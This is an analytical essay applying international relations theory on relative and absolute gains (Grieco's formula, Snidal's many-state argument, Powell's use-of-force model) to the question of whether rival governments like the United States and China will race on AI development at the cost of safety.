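# Relative and absolute gains between states, and the AI risks governments accept

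## Anarchy, cooperation and the question of who gains more

Two governments developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can proceed carefully, or they can race by giving up safety measures to develop it faster. Racing may bring a country to powerful systems before its rival, but it raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin them both. Each government watches the other but can't be sure what it will do. Whether a government takes the risk depends partly on how likely it thinks the disaster is. It also depends on whether the government judges an outcome by how well it does itself or by how well it does against its rival. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about which of these standards states use.

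In international relations, a state's absolute gains are what it gains from an outcome, whatever others gain. Its relative gains are the difference between its gain and its rival's. Suppose country A can sign one of two trade treaties with country B. A steel treaty would bring A $5 billion a year and B $8 billion, while a grain treaty would bring A $3 billion and B $1 billion. If A cares only about absolute gains, it prefers steel to grain, and either treaty to none. If A cares only about relative gains, it prefers grain to no treaty and no treaty to steel, because grain puts it $2 billion ahead of B and steel puts it $3 billion behind. It would therefore turn down $5 billion a year to keep B from getting $8 billion. B, counting the same way, would refuse the grain treaty. Two states that cared only about the gap between them could never both want an unequal treaty, and they would be indifferent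 to an equal one. Hardly anyone thinks real states care only about the gap, but scholars disagree about how much it matters to them and when.

### Anarchy and the prisoner's dilemma

Both sides of the argument start from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, not chaos. A state cannot sue as a firm can when a supplier breaks a contract, or call the police as a householder can.

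Anarchy makes cooperation harder without ruling it out. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, the policies each state chooses for its own reasons already suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation occurs when policies conflict and governments change them to fit one another. Trade is not harmonious, even though it gives consumers cheaper goods and exporters larger markets, because governments protect the industries that lose from it, which harms other countries. Some governments have also used trade to weaken their enemies. Keohane points out that even Adam Smith defended England's Navigation Acts, which restricted foreign shipping, because "defence is of much more importance than opulence".

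The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of how self-interested parties can miss a bargain that would help them both. In Keohane's version, a district attorney questions two guilty partners separately. If neither confesses, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five years. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

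The same structure can describe two states developing AI. The numbers in the table rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| | B is careful (cooperates) | B races (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races (defects)** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by holding back. Powell (1994) observes in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that a player in a single round of the game does strictly better by defecting, regardless of what the other does. A would race even if it were certain that B would not, so mistrust does not cause this result.

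That conclusion holds only if the rankings are right, and for AI they may not be. If racing alone is so likely to end in disaster that A would rather both sides were careful, the 4 drops below the 3 and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If instead both sides racing is worse for A than being left behind, A's best response to a racing rival is to give way, and the game is chicken. Which game two AI powers are playing depends on how much each fears falling behind and how likely it thinks disaster is. A state that cares about the gap with its rival will rank being left behind lower and getting ahead higher, and both changes push the game back towards the prisoner's dilemma.

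### Repeated play

States usually deal with one another repeatedly. When the same players expect to meet again, with no known last round, defecting now can lead to losses later. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984, revised 2006), Robert Axelrod describes computer tournaments he ran between strategies for the repeated game. The most robust was tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It never defects first, retaliates immediately against defection, resumes cooperating once the other player does, and is easy for opponents to understand.

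Whether A does better by cooperating with such a player depends on how much later rounds count. Here the rankings in the table serve as amounts, and each round counts for a fraction *w* of the round before, because A discounts the future or because dealings may break off. If A is careful in every round, it earns 3 each time, for a total of 3/(1 − *w*). If A races in every round, it earns 4 once and 2 from then on, for a total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Being careful earns at least as much whenever *w* is one half or more. At *w* = 0.9, the totals are 30 for care and 22 for racing. At *w* = 0.3, they are about 4.3 and 4.9, so A races. Political scientists call the weight of later rounds the shadow of the future, and Axelrod (2000) treats it as the basis of cooperation even among egoists.

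Keohane argued that much of international economic life meets these conditions. Talks on trade, money and energy go on continuously, a government can usually take back a concession if its partner reneges, and the important players are few enough to monitor each other. Institutions add to the incentive to cooperate by reserving benefits for members, as the International Energy Agency does with its emergency oil-sharing scheme. They also supply information, which matters because states can miss a good bargain through ignorance as well as greed. Keohane compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer too little, and owners of sound cars decline to sell.

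Repeated play probably encourages some cooperation on AI, but less than in a trade negotiation that both sides expect to continue for decades. AI development involves many steps, such as new models, new data centers and new export rules, and a rival can respond to each of them. But retaliation requires a next round, and there might not be one after a global disaster or after one state gained a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals. Even the expectation of a last round can undermine cooperation. If both states know which round is the last, nothing deters racing in that round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Keohane, following the political scientist Russell Hardin, doubted that real players reason this way. Tit for tat also requires each side to notice a defection, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under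 Anarchy*, counts the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the things that make reciprocity work. A foreign government may find it hard to tell whether a laboratory has run its safety tests or skipped them.

### Waltz's objection

Repeated play addresses the fear that a partner will break its word. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of neorealism, gives a reason for states to hold back from cooperating even when they expect their partners to keep every promise. As fellow realist John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumed that states are the main actors in a system with no authority above them, and that their first aim is to survive. From this, Waltz deduced that states care a great deal about their place in the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because that improves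 their odds of survival without guaranteeing it.

Waltz therefore expects a state that feels insecure to ask who will gain more from a profitable deal, where a secure state might ask only whether both will gain. B earns $3 billion a year more from the steel treaty than A does, and can spend the difference on warships. Even if B doesn't cheat and has no hostile plans when it signs, A may worry that B, or a later government of B, might one day use the money against it, and that A would have nobody to call on for help. On this view, A may be right to refuse the $5 billion even though the gain is real.

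The argument depends on a rival's wealth becoming a danger to one's own state, and that connection is sometimes remote. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, pointed out that Mearsheimer had qualified his own claim. He wrote that states in a realist world must be moved primarily by relative gains when they consider cooperating, but later in the same article he allowed that this might not hold where the threat of aggressive war is low, for example because nuclear forces that can survive a first strike make attack unattractive. Keohane and Martin concluded that it is more useful to ask under what conditions relative gains matter than whether they do. Military technology is one such condition, and the number of major powers is another. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes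 cooperation when only two actors are involved. This finding may bear on AI competition, which many people describe as a contest between two countries.

### What the two schools share and where they part

Neorealism is the theory that anarchy makes states guard their security and power, and therefore care about relative gains. Its main opponent, neoliberal institutionalism, holds that self-interested states can sustain cooperation under anarchy through repeated dealings and institutions. Both theories treat states as the principal actors and as rational egoists, meaning that each state consistently pursues its own interests and does not value the welfare of others for its own sake. Both accept that no higher authority can enforce agreements, and neither expects cooperation between states that have no interests in common. Keohane adopted the realist view of the state to show that realist pessimism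 does not follow from realist premises. Neoliberals also do not see institutions as a cure for war. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions make a difference alongside power, and that their theory applies to security as well as trade.

Neoliberals and neorealists disagree about why anarchy makes cooperation difficult. Neoliberals think the main obstacle is cheating, since nobody enforces agreements, and that monitoring and retaliation can reduce it. Neorealists emphasize that nobody protects states, so a partner's larger gain is dangerous even if the partner is honest. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, accused the neoliberals of misunderstanding anarchy on this point and proposed a formula in which a rival's lead directly reduces a state's own payoff. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, doubted that the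 two schools need to assume different preferences. He built a model in which a state that cares only about its own welfare may still fear a rival's lead when states would lose little by using force.

Cheating and unequal gains are separate problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved. Perfect inspection of the steel treaty would assure A that B was complying, but A would still fall $3 billion further behind every year. A treaty that split the gains evenly would close the gap but give B no less reason to cheat. Keohane and Martin conceded that early neoliberals had said too little about how gains are divided. Two states often prefer different cooperative arrangements and may fail to agree on any, even though neither would cheat. Keohane and Martin argued that institutions can help here too, by making one arrangement the obvious choice or by disclosing what each side is getting so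 that the gains even out over time. A neorealist could answer that good information about a gap may instead confirm a state's worst fears.

More recently, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the contrast itself is badly drawn, using the border agreement that China and India signed in 1993. The agreement confirmed a line that China had largely imposed on India after the war of 1962. China kept what it had, and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was a benefit of the agreement but did not change how the two had divided the territory, because gains from dividing a fixed good are relative by nature. This is a fair warning against calling every pleasant side effect an absolute gain. But India could have got less than it wanted and still have been better off with the agreement than without it, and the older question remains of whether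 a state would refuse such an agreement because its rival gained more.

### The United States, China and catastrophe

The rivalry between the United States and China makes the question urgent. They compete over AI models, chips and supply chains while exploring ways to manage the technology's growing risks, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026). The American lead has shrunk. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that Chinese advances had put American companies under pressure and left American policymakers with a choice of direction. Washington has relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced chips, but restricted chips still reach China. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*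 (2026), a commentary on that testimony, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. It also notes that the US Commerce Department had just issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology.

Chip controls resemble A's refusal of the steel treaty, because American firms give up sales so that China has less computing power. But a government that cared only about its own safety would do the same if it expected the chips to end up in weapons, so the controls do not prove that Washington values being ahead for its own sake. The two countries also may not be running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Countries can also compete hard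 without giving up safety measures, although hard competition can easily lead them to give those measures up.

Catastrophe here means an AI disaster that ruins every state, whoever caused it. An accident that cripples one country's power grid does not qualify, and neither does one country's use of AI to defeat another. The narrow definition matters because in a catastrophe of this kind both countries lose everything, so the gap between them disappears. If a rival develops powerful AI safely and first, the other country survives, perhaps richer than before but far behind. A government that judges outcomes by absolute gains would find that far better than catastrophe. One that cares enough about the gap might see little difference between the two outcomes, and might then run a considerable risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second.

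## Relative gains as a preference: Grieco's formula and Snidal's reply

How little difference a government sees between coming second and catastrophe depends on how much it cares about the gap with its rival. Joseph Grieco gave political scientists a way to express this as a number. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, he wrote a state's utility, meaning the value it places on an outcome, as

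*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k*, the sensitivity coefficient, is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. The state subtracts *k* times the gap from its own gain when its partner gains more, and adds *k* times the gap when it gains more than its partner. A state with a *k* of zero would care only about its own gain, and the larger *k* is, the closer a state comes to caring only about the gap.

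Suppose a deal would bring A 5 and B 10. Its value to A is 5 − 5*k*, so A accepts if *k* is below 1 and refuses if *k* is above 1. More generally, a state accepts a deal that favors its partner when *V* is greater than *k*(*W* − *V*), which is the same as

*k* < *V*/(*W* − *V*)

The threshold depends on how lopsided the deal is, not its size. A deal worth 50 to A and 100 to B has the same threshold, 1, as a deal worth 5 and 10, so making an unequal deal ten times larger won't win over a state that objects to the split. Changing the split is much more effective. If *k* is 2, A refuses the deal worth 5 and 10, but B can get A to accept by giving it slightly more than 1, because each unit transferred narrows the gap by two.

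The formula also shows that a moderate concern for the gap changes which deal a state prefers long before it makes the state refuse deals. Of the two treaties in the introduction, steel (5 for A, 8 for B) is worth 5 − 3*k* to A, and grain (3 for A, 1 for B) is worth 3 + 2*k*. A prefers grain once *k* passes 0.4, but if nothing better were on offer, it would still sign the steel treaty until *k* reached about 1.7. B refuses grain once its own *k* passes 0.5. If *k* is 1 for both countries, they will argue over which treaty to sign, but both would accept steel.

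### Where the formula and Grieco's argument part company

Grieco's prose was stricter than his formula. He called states "defensive positionalists", whose basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. He concluded that a state will turn down, leave or sharply limit a cooperative arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, however large its own gains. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula does not support this. If a deal brings one state 25 and the other 60, the first state should refuse under Grieco's rule. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, so the state accepts. The mismatch is even greater when the gap is small, since a state offered 25 against its partner's 26 would refuse only if *k* were above 25.

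Lieshout took this as a fault in the formula. It seems better to read it as a correction to the prose, because a state that rejected every bargain in which its partner gained slightly more would hardly trade at all.

The word "defensive" also fits the formula badly. Grieco thought that falling behind matters more to states than getting ahead, but his formula gives both the same weight. As a result, a state with a *k* of 1 would give up $1 billion to make its rival lose more than $2 billion. Some economic warfare does work this way, but it isn't defensive. A formula closer to Grieco's argument would apply *k* only when the partner is ahead.

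Lieshout's more serious objection concerns the status quo. Grieco's rule compares a state's gain with its partner's but leaves out what will happen to the state if there is no deal. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The remedy is to compare the state's utility with the deal to its utility without it. If *k* is 3, the deal worth 5 to A and 10 to B has a utility of −10 for A, which suggests A should refuse. But if each country would lose 20 without the deal, refusing has a utility of −20, and A should sign. A state may also reject a deal that favors it over its partner because it is better off as things are.

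### What raises and lowers *k*

Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies, because a friend today may be an enemy later. He expected it to be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an old ally, higher on security than on economic welfare, and higher for a state whose relative power has been declining than for a rising one. He also expected it to be higher when a state can easily turn gains into capabilities and use them in other areas.

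Lieshout emphasized the balance between the two states instead. When one is much stronger, neither has much reason to mind a modest gain by the other. As they approach equality, each is more likely to see any increase in the other's capabilities as a threat, especially if the international system is too unpredictable for them to form stable expectations. This difference from Grieco's account matters for AI. Both accounts imply that the United States will become more sensitive to the gap as China narrows the American lead. China, as the rising power, should become less sensitive on Grieco's view and more sensitive on Lieshout's.

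The kind of good at stake also matters. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, describe work by German scholars who separated goods that states judge relatively, such as guns, from goods that they judge absolutely, such as butter. A country's satisfaction with its weapons depends on how many its competitors have, but its people can enjoy butter regardless of how much other countries have. The scholars expected agreement to be easiest over goods judged absolutely, and hardest over goods judged relatively and over conflicts of principle. Manfred Efinger and Michael Zürn tested this by using a data bank of East-West conflicts to count how often the parties reached agreement in each type of dispute, and the results supported it. AI is hard to classify this way because the same model may help a hospital read scans and help an army choose targets. A government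 that can't separate the two uses has some reason to judge all of its AI relative to its competitors' AI, as it does with weapons.

Both schools accept that *k* varies with circumstances, but according to *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), neither thinks the variation is large enough to undermine its own conclusions. They can't both be right about the same case, because for gains of a given size, *k* is either above the threshold or below it.

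### Fear for security and pride in standing

A state can have a positive *k* for two reasons. It may fear that its partner will use a lead to threaten it, which is the reason Grieco gave. Or it may value its national standing for its own sake, as people sometimes want to earn more than their neighbors without fearing them. The formula is the same in both cases, but the two motives can lead to opposite choices.

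Suppose A and B could build a space telescope together. B would lead the project and get most of the credit, and the discoveries would be worth 5 to A and 10 to B. The telescope would not help B's armed forces, so if A minds B's gains only when they endanger it, *k* is close to zero and A joins. If A minds being outshone and its *k* is 1.5, the project is worth 5 − 7.5, or −2.5, to A, and it stays out. Now suppose B's larger share comes instead from secret engineering work that would make its submarines quieter, and that no other country would ever hear of it. If A fears for its security, it now has a good reason to refuse, but if it cares about prestige, it may well join, since a lead that nobody sees would do little to diminish its standing.

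The remedy depends on the motive. A reliable ally or a nuclear force that can survive a first strike should reduce a *k* that comes from fear, but it would do little for one that comes from wounded pride, where shared credit or a joint announcement might work better. The motive also affects how much risk of catastrophe a state will accept. A state that wants a lead in order to survive has no reason to pursue it if doing so adds more risk to its survival than the lead removes, while a state that wants to be first for its own sake might still do so.

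Putting *k* into a formula does not explain why states care about the gap, because *k* can stand for either motive. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on Powell to make this complaint against the whole debate. Economists assume that a firm tries to maximize profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and they explain differences in its behavior by the market it faces. In international relations, the two schools instead gave states different preferences and argued about which were correct. Evidence can't easily settle that argument, because it is about what to assume. Anarchy alone can't account for *k* either, since anarchy is constant while concern about relative gains varies.

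The complaint is strong, but *k* is still useful. A measure of how much a government minds the gap is helpful even if its origin is unclear, just as a measure of how much an investor dislikes risk is helpful to a bank. Grieco's own list also partly explains where *k* comes from, since a rival's lead would be dangerous under most of the conditions on it. Powell went further, deriving the concern from the use of force instead of assuming a preference.

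### Two states

With Grieco's formula, we can calculate how much states must care about the gap between their gains for a stag hunt to become a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the gains of two countries developing AI in a stag hunt, and country A's utility under the formula.

| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain | A's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B is careful | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2*k* |
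| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A is careful, B races | 1 | 3 | 1 − 2*k* |

If *k* is below one half, A's best response to a careful B is to be careful too, and trust is enough to keep both of them safe. Once *k* passes one half, racing alone is worth more than 4 to A, so A races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 2 each, even though the gains themselves have not changed. In chicken, a state with a large enough *k* will also no longer give way to a racing rival.

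Snidal saw this effect as an important justification for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma in the two-state case. He added that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute gains. In the table, for instance, the stag hunt remains a stag hunt for any *k* under one half.

When countries already face a prisoner's dilemma, concern about the gap makes repeated play less effective at sustaining cooperation. In the introduction's example, being careful was worthwhile as long as each round counted for at least half as much as the round before. Under Grieco's formula, a state that races alone gets 4 + 3*k* instead of 4, because it finishes 3 ahead of its rival, and the required fraction rises from one half to (1 + 3*k*)/(2 + 3*k*). That is four fifths when *k* is 1 and seven eighths when *k* is 2. Governments must therefore be more patient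 to cooperate, but some degree of patience is enough however large *k* is.

Unequal rewards are a harder problem. Suppose that when both countries are careful, A gains 3 and B gains 5. Mutual care is worth 3 − 2*k* to A, so if *k* is above one half, A would rather both countries raced. Patience and monitoring won't help, because A doesn't want the agreement even if B keeps it. Grieco's criticism of the neoliberals is strongest in this case, which requires both unequal rewards and a large *k*.

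### More than two states

A deal that helps a partner can still improve a state's position when there are other states to keep up with. Suppose there are *n* equal states, and two of them, A and B, make a deal that gives each of them *g* and the others nothing. A gives weight *r* to the gap between its own gain and the average gain of all the other states, and weight 1 − *r* to its own gain. With two states, this is Grieco's formula on a different scale, and an *r* of one half corresponds to a *k* of 1.

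Only B gains among the other *n* − 1 states, so their average gain is *g*/(*n* − 1). A is therefore ahead of the average by *g* − *g*/(*n* − 1), and the deal is worth

(1 − *r*)*g* + *r*[*g* − *g*/(*n* − 1)] = *g*(1 − *r*/(*n* − 1))

If there are only two states, the deal is worth *g*(1 − *r*) to A, which falls to zero when A cares only about the gap. If there are three, the same A values the deal at half of *g*, because the two partners gain equally and both gain relative to the third state. With eleven states it values the deal at nine tenths of *g*, so even a government that wanted only to outdo others would then have good reason to cooperate.

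A would also have reason to worry about being left out. If B signs with C instead, the states other than A gain 2*g*/(*n* − 1) on average, and A is behind. Refusing a partner because it might gain too much can therefore leave A behind, which is what A was trying to avoid.

The effect also holds when gains are unequal. If A gains *V* and B gains *W*, the deal is worth *V* − *rW*/(*n* − 1) to A. With *r* at one half, the deal that brings A 5 and B 10 is worth nothing to A in a world of two states, 2.5 in a world of three and 4.5 in a world of eleven. Snidal concluded that relative gains cannot support the realist case against cooperation, although they may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

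Grieco did not accept this. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he argued that the assumptions in Snidal's analysis let Snidal avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis in the same exchange and offered a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. He said this proof did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco.

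The derivation above assumes that A spreads its concern evenly over every other state. A realist might well dispute this, and governments do not usually behave this way. If a share *s* of A's concern falls on B, the deal is worth *V* − *rsW*, however many states there are. With an even spread, *s* is 1/(*n* − 1) and shrinks as states are added. If A watches only B, *s* is 1, and adding other states makes no difference. In the example, a government that directed four fifths of its concern at B would value the deal at 1, compared with zero in the two-state case and 4.5 if it watched ten states equally.

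In AI, the United States and China may each measure themselves mainly against the other, even though there are close to two hundred states and several have serious AI companies. To the extent that they do, Snidal's many-state result gives little reason for optimism about a deal between them. It gives more reason for optimism about deals that either might make with third countries, because those deals would help the United States or China keep up with the other.

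Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, argued that states compare percentage gains instead of amounts, and that new states in the modern world usually appear because an old one has broken up. He showed that, with these two changes in assumptions, concern about relative gains can keep inhibiting cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases. The same gain is a larger percentage for a smaller state. If A has 100 and B has 50, a deal that gives each of them 5 increases A's resources by 5 percent and B's by 10 percent. A leading AI power that compares percentages may therefore object to sharing equally with a country that is behind it.

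### Safety as a public good

The discussion so far has assumed that only the partners benefit from their deal. A public good is one that everyone receives, including those who did nothing to provide it. In *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, the applicant reports having shown in a master's dissertation that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods when there are many states and they care about both relative and absolute gains.

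A small change to the derivation makes it clear how this could happen. Suppose A and B each pay a cost *c*, and all *n* states receive a benefit *b*. A gains *b* − *c*. The other states gain *b* − *c*/(*n* − 1) on average, because B is the only one of them that pays. With the same weights as before, the arrangement is worth

(1 − *r*)*b* − *c*(1 − *r*/(*n* − 1))

to A. Adding states now makes the cost weigh more heavily, since there are more outsiders who get the benefit free and move ahead of the states that paid. Let the benefit be 5, the cost 3 and *r* one half. In a world of two states, the arrangement is worth 1 to A. With four states it is worth nothing, and with eleven it is worth −0.35, so A refuses, although it would be better off by 2 in absolute terms in every case.

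Protection from a shared disaster is this kind of good. If the United States and China slowed their AI laboratories to make them safer, other countries would share in the lower risk of catastrophe without giving up any speed, and could use the time to catch up. Those countries might also cause the catastrophe themselves, so the slowdown would give less protection. If every state slowed down, none would fall behind, and the arrangement would again be worth 1 to A, however many states there were. But including every state may make it harder for them to trust each other, because, as Lieshout notes, cooperation is easier in groups small enough for members to notice when somebody fails to perform.

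A large enough benefit can outweigh all of this. When there are many outsiders, A takes part if *b* exceeds roughly *c*/(1 − *r*). A government that gives equal weight to its own gain and to the gap will take part if safety is worth at least twice its cost. One that puts nine tenths of the weight on the gap will take part only if safety is worth at least ten times its cost.

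## Powell's model: when force turns a rival's lead into a loss

Grieco and Snidal both began with states that care about the gap between their own gains and a rival's, whereas in Powell's 1991 model each state wants only to be as well off as possible. Powell showed that changes in the states' situation, above all in how much they would lose by using force, can alter how far they cooperate and how concerned they seem to be about relative gains, even though their preferences stay the same. Many of the differences between neorealism and neoliberal institutionalism then appear as special cases of a single model.

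As in Waltz's argument, a rival's gain can become a state's own loss because the rival can spend it on weapons. *The Relative Gains Problem*, a short teaching text from Game Theory 101, says a state may therefore prefer no trade to an extremely unequal deal. The state loses nothing on the day it signs such a deal, but a government that looks ahead will count what its rival might later take from it like any other loss.

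The game below works on the same principle. It is a simplified illustration with invented payoffs, not the game in Powell's article.

### Trade with a known last round

Two countries trade for two periods. In each period, both choose at the same time whether to open their markets, set a tariff or close the border. A large country can profit from a tariff, because foreign sellers may have to cut their prices when its importers buy less. The table shows what each country earns in one period, with A's earnings first.

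| | B opens | B sets a tariff | B closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 20, 20 | 5, 25 | 0, 0 |
| **A sets a tariff** | 25, 5 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A closes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If neither country could close the border, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, and both would set tariffs in every period. If B opened in the first period, A could earn 35 by setting a tariff (25, then 10), but only 30 by opening too.

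The option to close the border makes punishment possible. Suppose both countries plan to open in the first period and set tariffs in the second, but to close the border in the second if either cheats in the first. A now earns 20 + 10 = 30 by keeping to the plan and 25 + 0 = 25 by cheating, so it opens. The threat is believable because neither country can earn anything by keeping its side open once the other has closed.

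Cooperation can therefore survive a known last round, unlike in the introduction's argument, if there is more than one stable way to play that round. Powell cites the economists Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna, who analyzed finitely repeated games in 1985. The threat has a weakness, though, because after A cheats, both countries would earn more from tariffs than from a closed border, so A may hope to persuade B to settle for tariffs. If A is confident that it can, it will cheat.

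### The option to attack

Suppose the two countries also share something worth fighting over, such as a disputed region. It is worth 100, and each country holds half. After the first period, either of them can attack, and the winner takes everything. If they have earned the same amount, each has an even chance of winning. If one is ahead by *D* points, its chance of winning is

1/2 + 0.01*D*

which reaches certainty at a lead of 50. Each side also pays the cost of fighting, *c*, which is what a state loses by using force even if it wins. Leaving aside trade in the second period for the moment, the leader can expect an attack to bring it

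100(1/2 + 0.01*D*) − *c* = 50 + *D* − *c*

The leader already holds 50, so an attack is worthwhile only if its lead is greater than the cost of fighting. Leads of up to 10 points are harmless when fighting costs 10, and leads of up to 30 are harmless when it costs 30. If fighting costs more than 50, no lead makes an attack worthwhile, because even a certain victory would gain the leader only the other half of the region. For a stake *S*, an attack is worthwhile when 0.01 × *D* × *S* is greater than *c*, so if the region were worth 200 and fighting cost 10, any lead above 5 would be dangerous.

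Now suppose B offers A a treaty that would bring A 10 points and B 25, giving B a lead of 15. If fighting costs 20, B will not attack. A would have 60 with the treaty and 50 without it, so it signs. If fighting costs 10, B will attack, with a 65 percent chance of winning. A would then expect 10 from the treaty and 35 from the region, less 10 for the war, for a total of 35. It therefore refuses the treaty and keeps its 50.

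A wants to have as much as possible in both cases. But someone who saw only its decisions might conclude that A cares about absolute gains in the first case and relative gains in the second.

B could save the treaty by giving A slightly more than 2.5 of its 25 points. B's lead would then fall below 10, B would no longer have a reason to attack, and both countries would be better off than without the treaty. A promise not to attack would be less useful, because A knows that B would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. B may be sincere when it makes the promise, but nothing will force B to keep it after the treaty has made B stronger.

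### When punishment no longer works

The same option to attack can also undermine the plan to open markets. If A sets a tariff in the first period while B opens, A gets 20 points ahead. A can then either attack or accept the closed border as its punishment. The table gives A's total from both periods of trade and from the region, assuming war ends trade.

| What A does while B opens | A's total if fighting costs 30 | A's total if fighting costs 10 |
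|---|---|---|
| Opens, then both set tariffs | 80 | 80 |
| Sets a tariff, then accepts a closed border | 75 | 75 |
| Sets a tariff, then attacks | 65 | 85 |

When fighting costs 30, A does best by opening its market. The threat of a closed border deters cheating, and the countries cooperate much as neoliberals would expect. When fighting costs 10, A does best by cheating and then attacking. B knows this and will not open its market, and A will not open its own for the same reason. Both set tariffs in both periods and finish with 70 instead of 80. Cooperation breaks down once the cost of fighting falls below 15, the point at which cheating and attacking would bring A exactly 80.

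No war takes place in either case. When fighting takes few resources, the countries trade less so that they stay level and neither has a reason to attack. The possibility of war can therefore affect trade even when no war occurs.

When fighting takes few resources, closing the border is a weaker punishment, because it only hurts a country that still wants to trade. A country that expects to win a war can ignore the threat. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* points out that two players are in a different game once either can eliminate the other.

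The example assumes that every point of a lead improves a country's chances in war. But governments decide how much of their income to spend on arms, and trade can affect that decision. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Trading with the Enemy*, modeled two adversaries that arm to fight over productive resources. Trade gave each country less incentive to arm, however heavily the other was armed, because arming affected the prices at which it traded. If the countries started with a similar mix of resources, both spent less on the conflict and also got the usual gains from trade. If their resources were very different, trade could lead one of them to arm more, and it might not leave both better off. Refusing to trade with a rival is therefore not always the safer choice.

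### Cause and effect

In his 1994 review essay, Powell argued that the two schools had confused an effect with a cause. States do sometimes worry about relative gains, but how much depends on the dangers around them, such as how easy it is to attack. Scholars therefore need to explain the concern rather than assume it.

Powell allowed that Grieco's formula might be a "reduced form", meaning an equation that summarizes the result of a process without describing the process itself. The example shows what this would look like. When B is going to attack, each point of its lead takes one point from what A can expect to keep of the region. Apart from the cost of the war, A's total is

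50 + *V* − (*W* − *V*)

where *V* is A's gain from the treaty and *W* is B's. This is Grieco's formula with a *k* of 1, plus the 50 that A started with. If the region were worth 200, *k* would be 2. If fighting were too costly for B to attack, *k* would be zero.

On this reading, *k* describes a state's circumstances as much as its character. If two countries could not gain by fighting, an estimate of *k* from their trade talks would poorly predict how they would behave after a new weapon made attacking worthwhile. Assuming that two old enemies will always mind each other's gains might be just as misleading, since a change in military technology could give them less reason to.

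Grieco objected, in his 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, that Powell had left out other sources of concern about relative gains. Economic pressure could be one, since a richer partner can hold out longer in a trade dispute or buy up important suppliers, even when the other state is an ally it would never attack. Powell replied in 1994 that a separate term for relative gains may be right for a particular model, but that Grieco was wrong to think every model needs one.

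The reply is persuasive for any concern that has a practical cause. If a partner's wealth helps it win trade disputes, a model can include those disputes and calculate how much a state should expect to lose, as the example does with war. But the objection limits what the cost of fighting can explain, since a state might have good reason to mind a partner's lead even if war were unthinkable. And if a government values national standing for its own sake, its concern really is a preference and can't be derived from a hidden danger.

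### Arms as bargaining power

A lead may also be useful to a state that does not intend to fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) analyzes a model in which two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also influence how the states settle a set of disputed issues.

This makes leads matter in some cases where the earlier example suggests they are harmless. Suppose nobody yet holds the region worth 100, and neither country can use it until they agree on a division or fight. Each would lose 20 by fighting, and B has a lead of 15 from the treaty. B could expect 65 − 20 = 45 from a war, and A could expect 35 − 20 = 15. An agreement would avoid the combined loss of 40, and if they shared that benefit equally, B would get 65 and A would get 35. Without the treaty they would be level, and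 each would get 50. Including the 10 it gains directly from the treaty, A would finish with 45 if it signed and 50 if it didn't, so it refuses.

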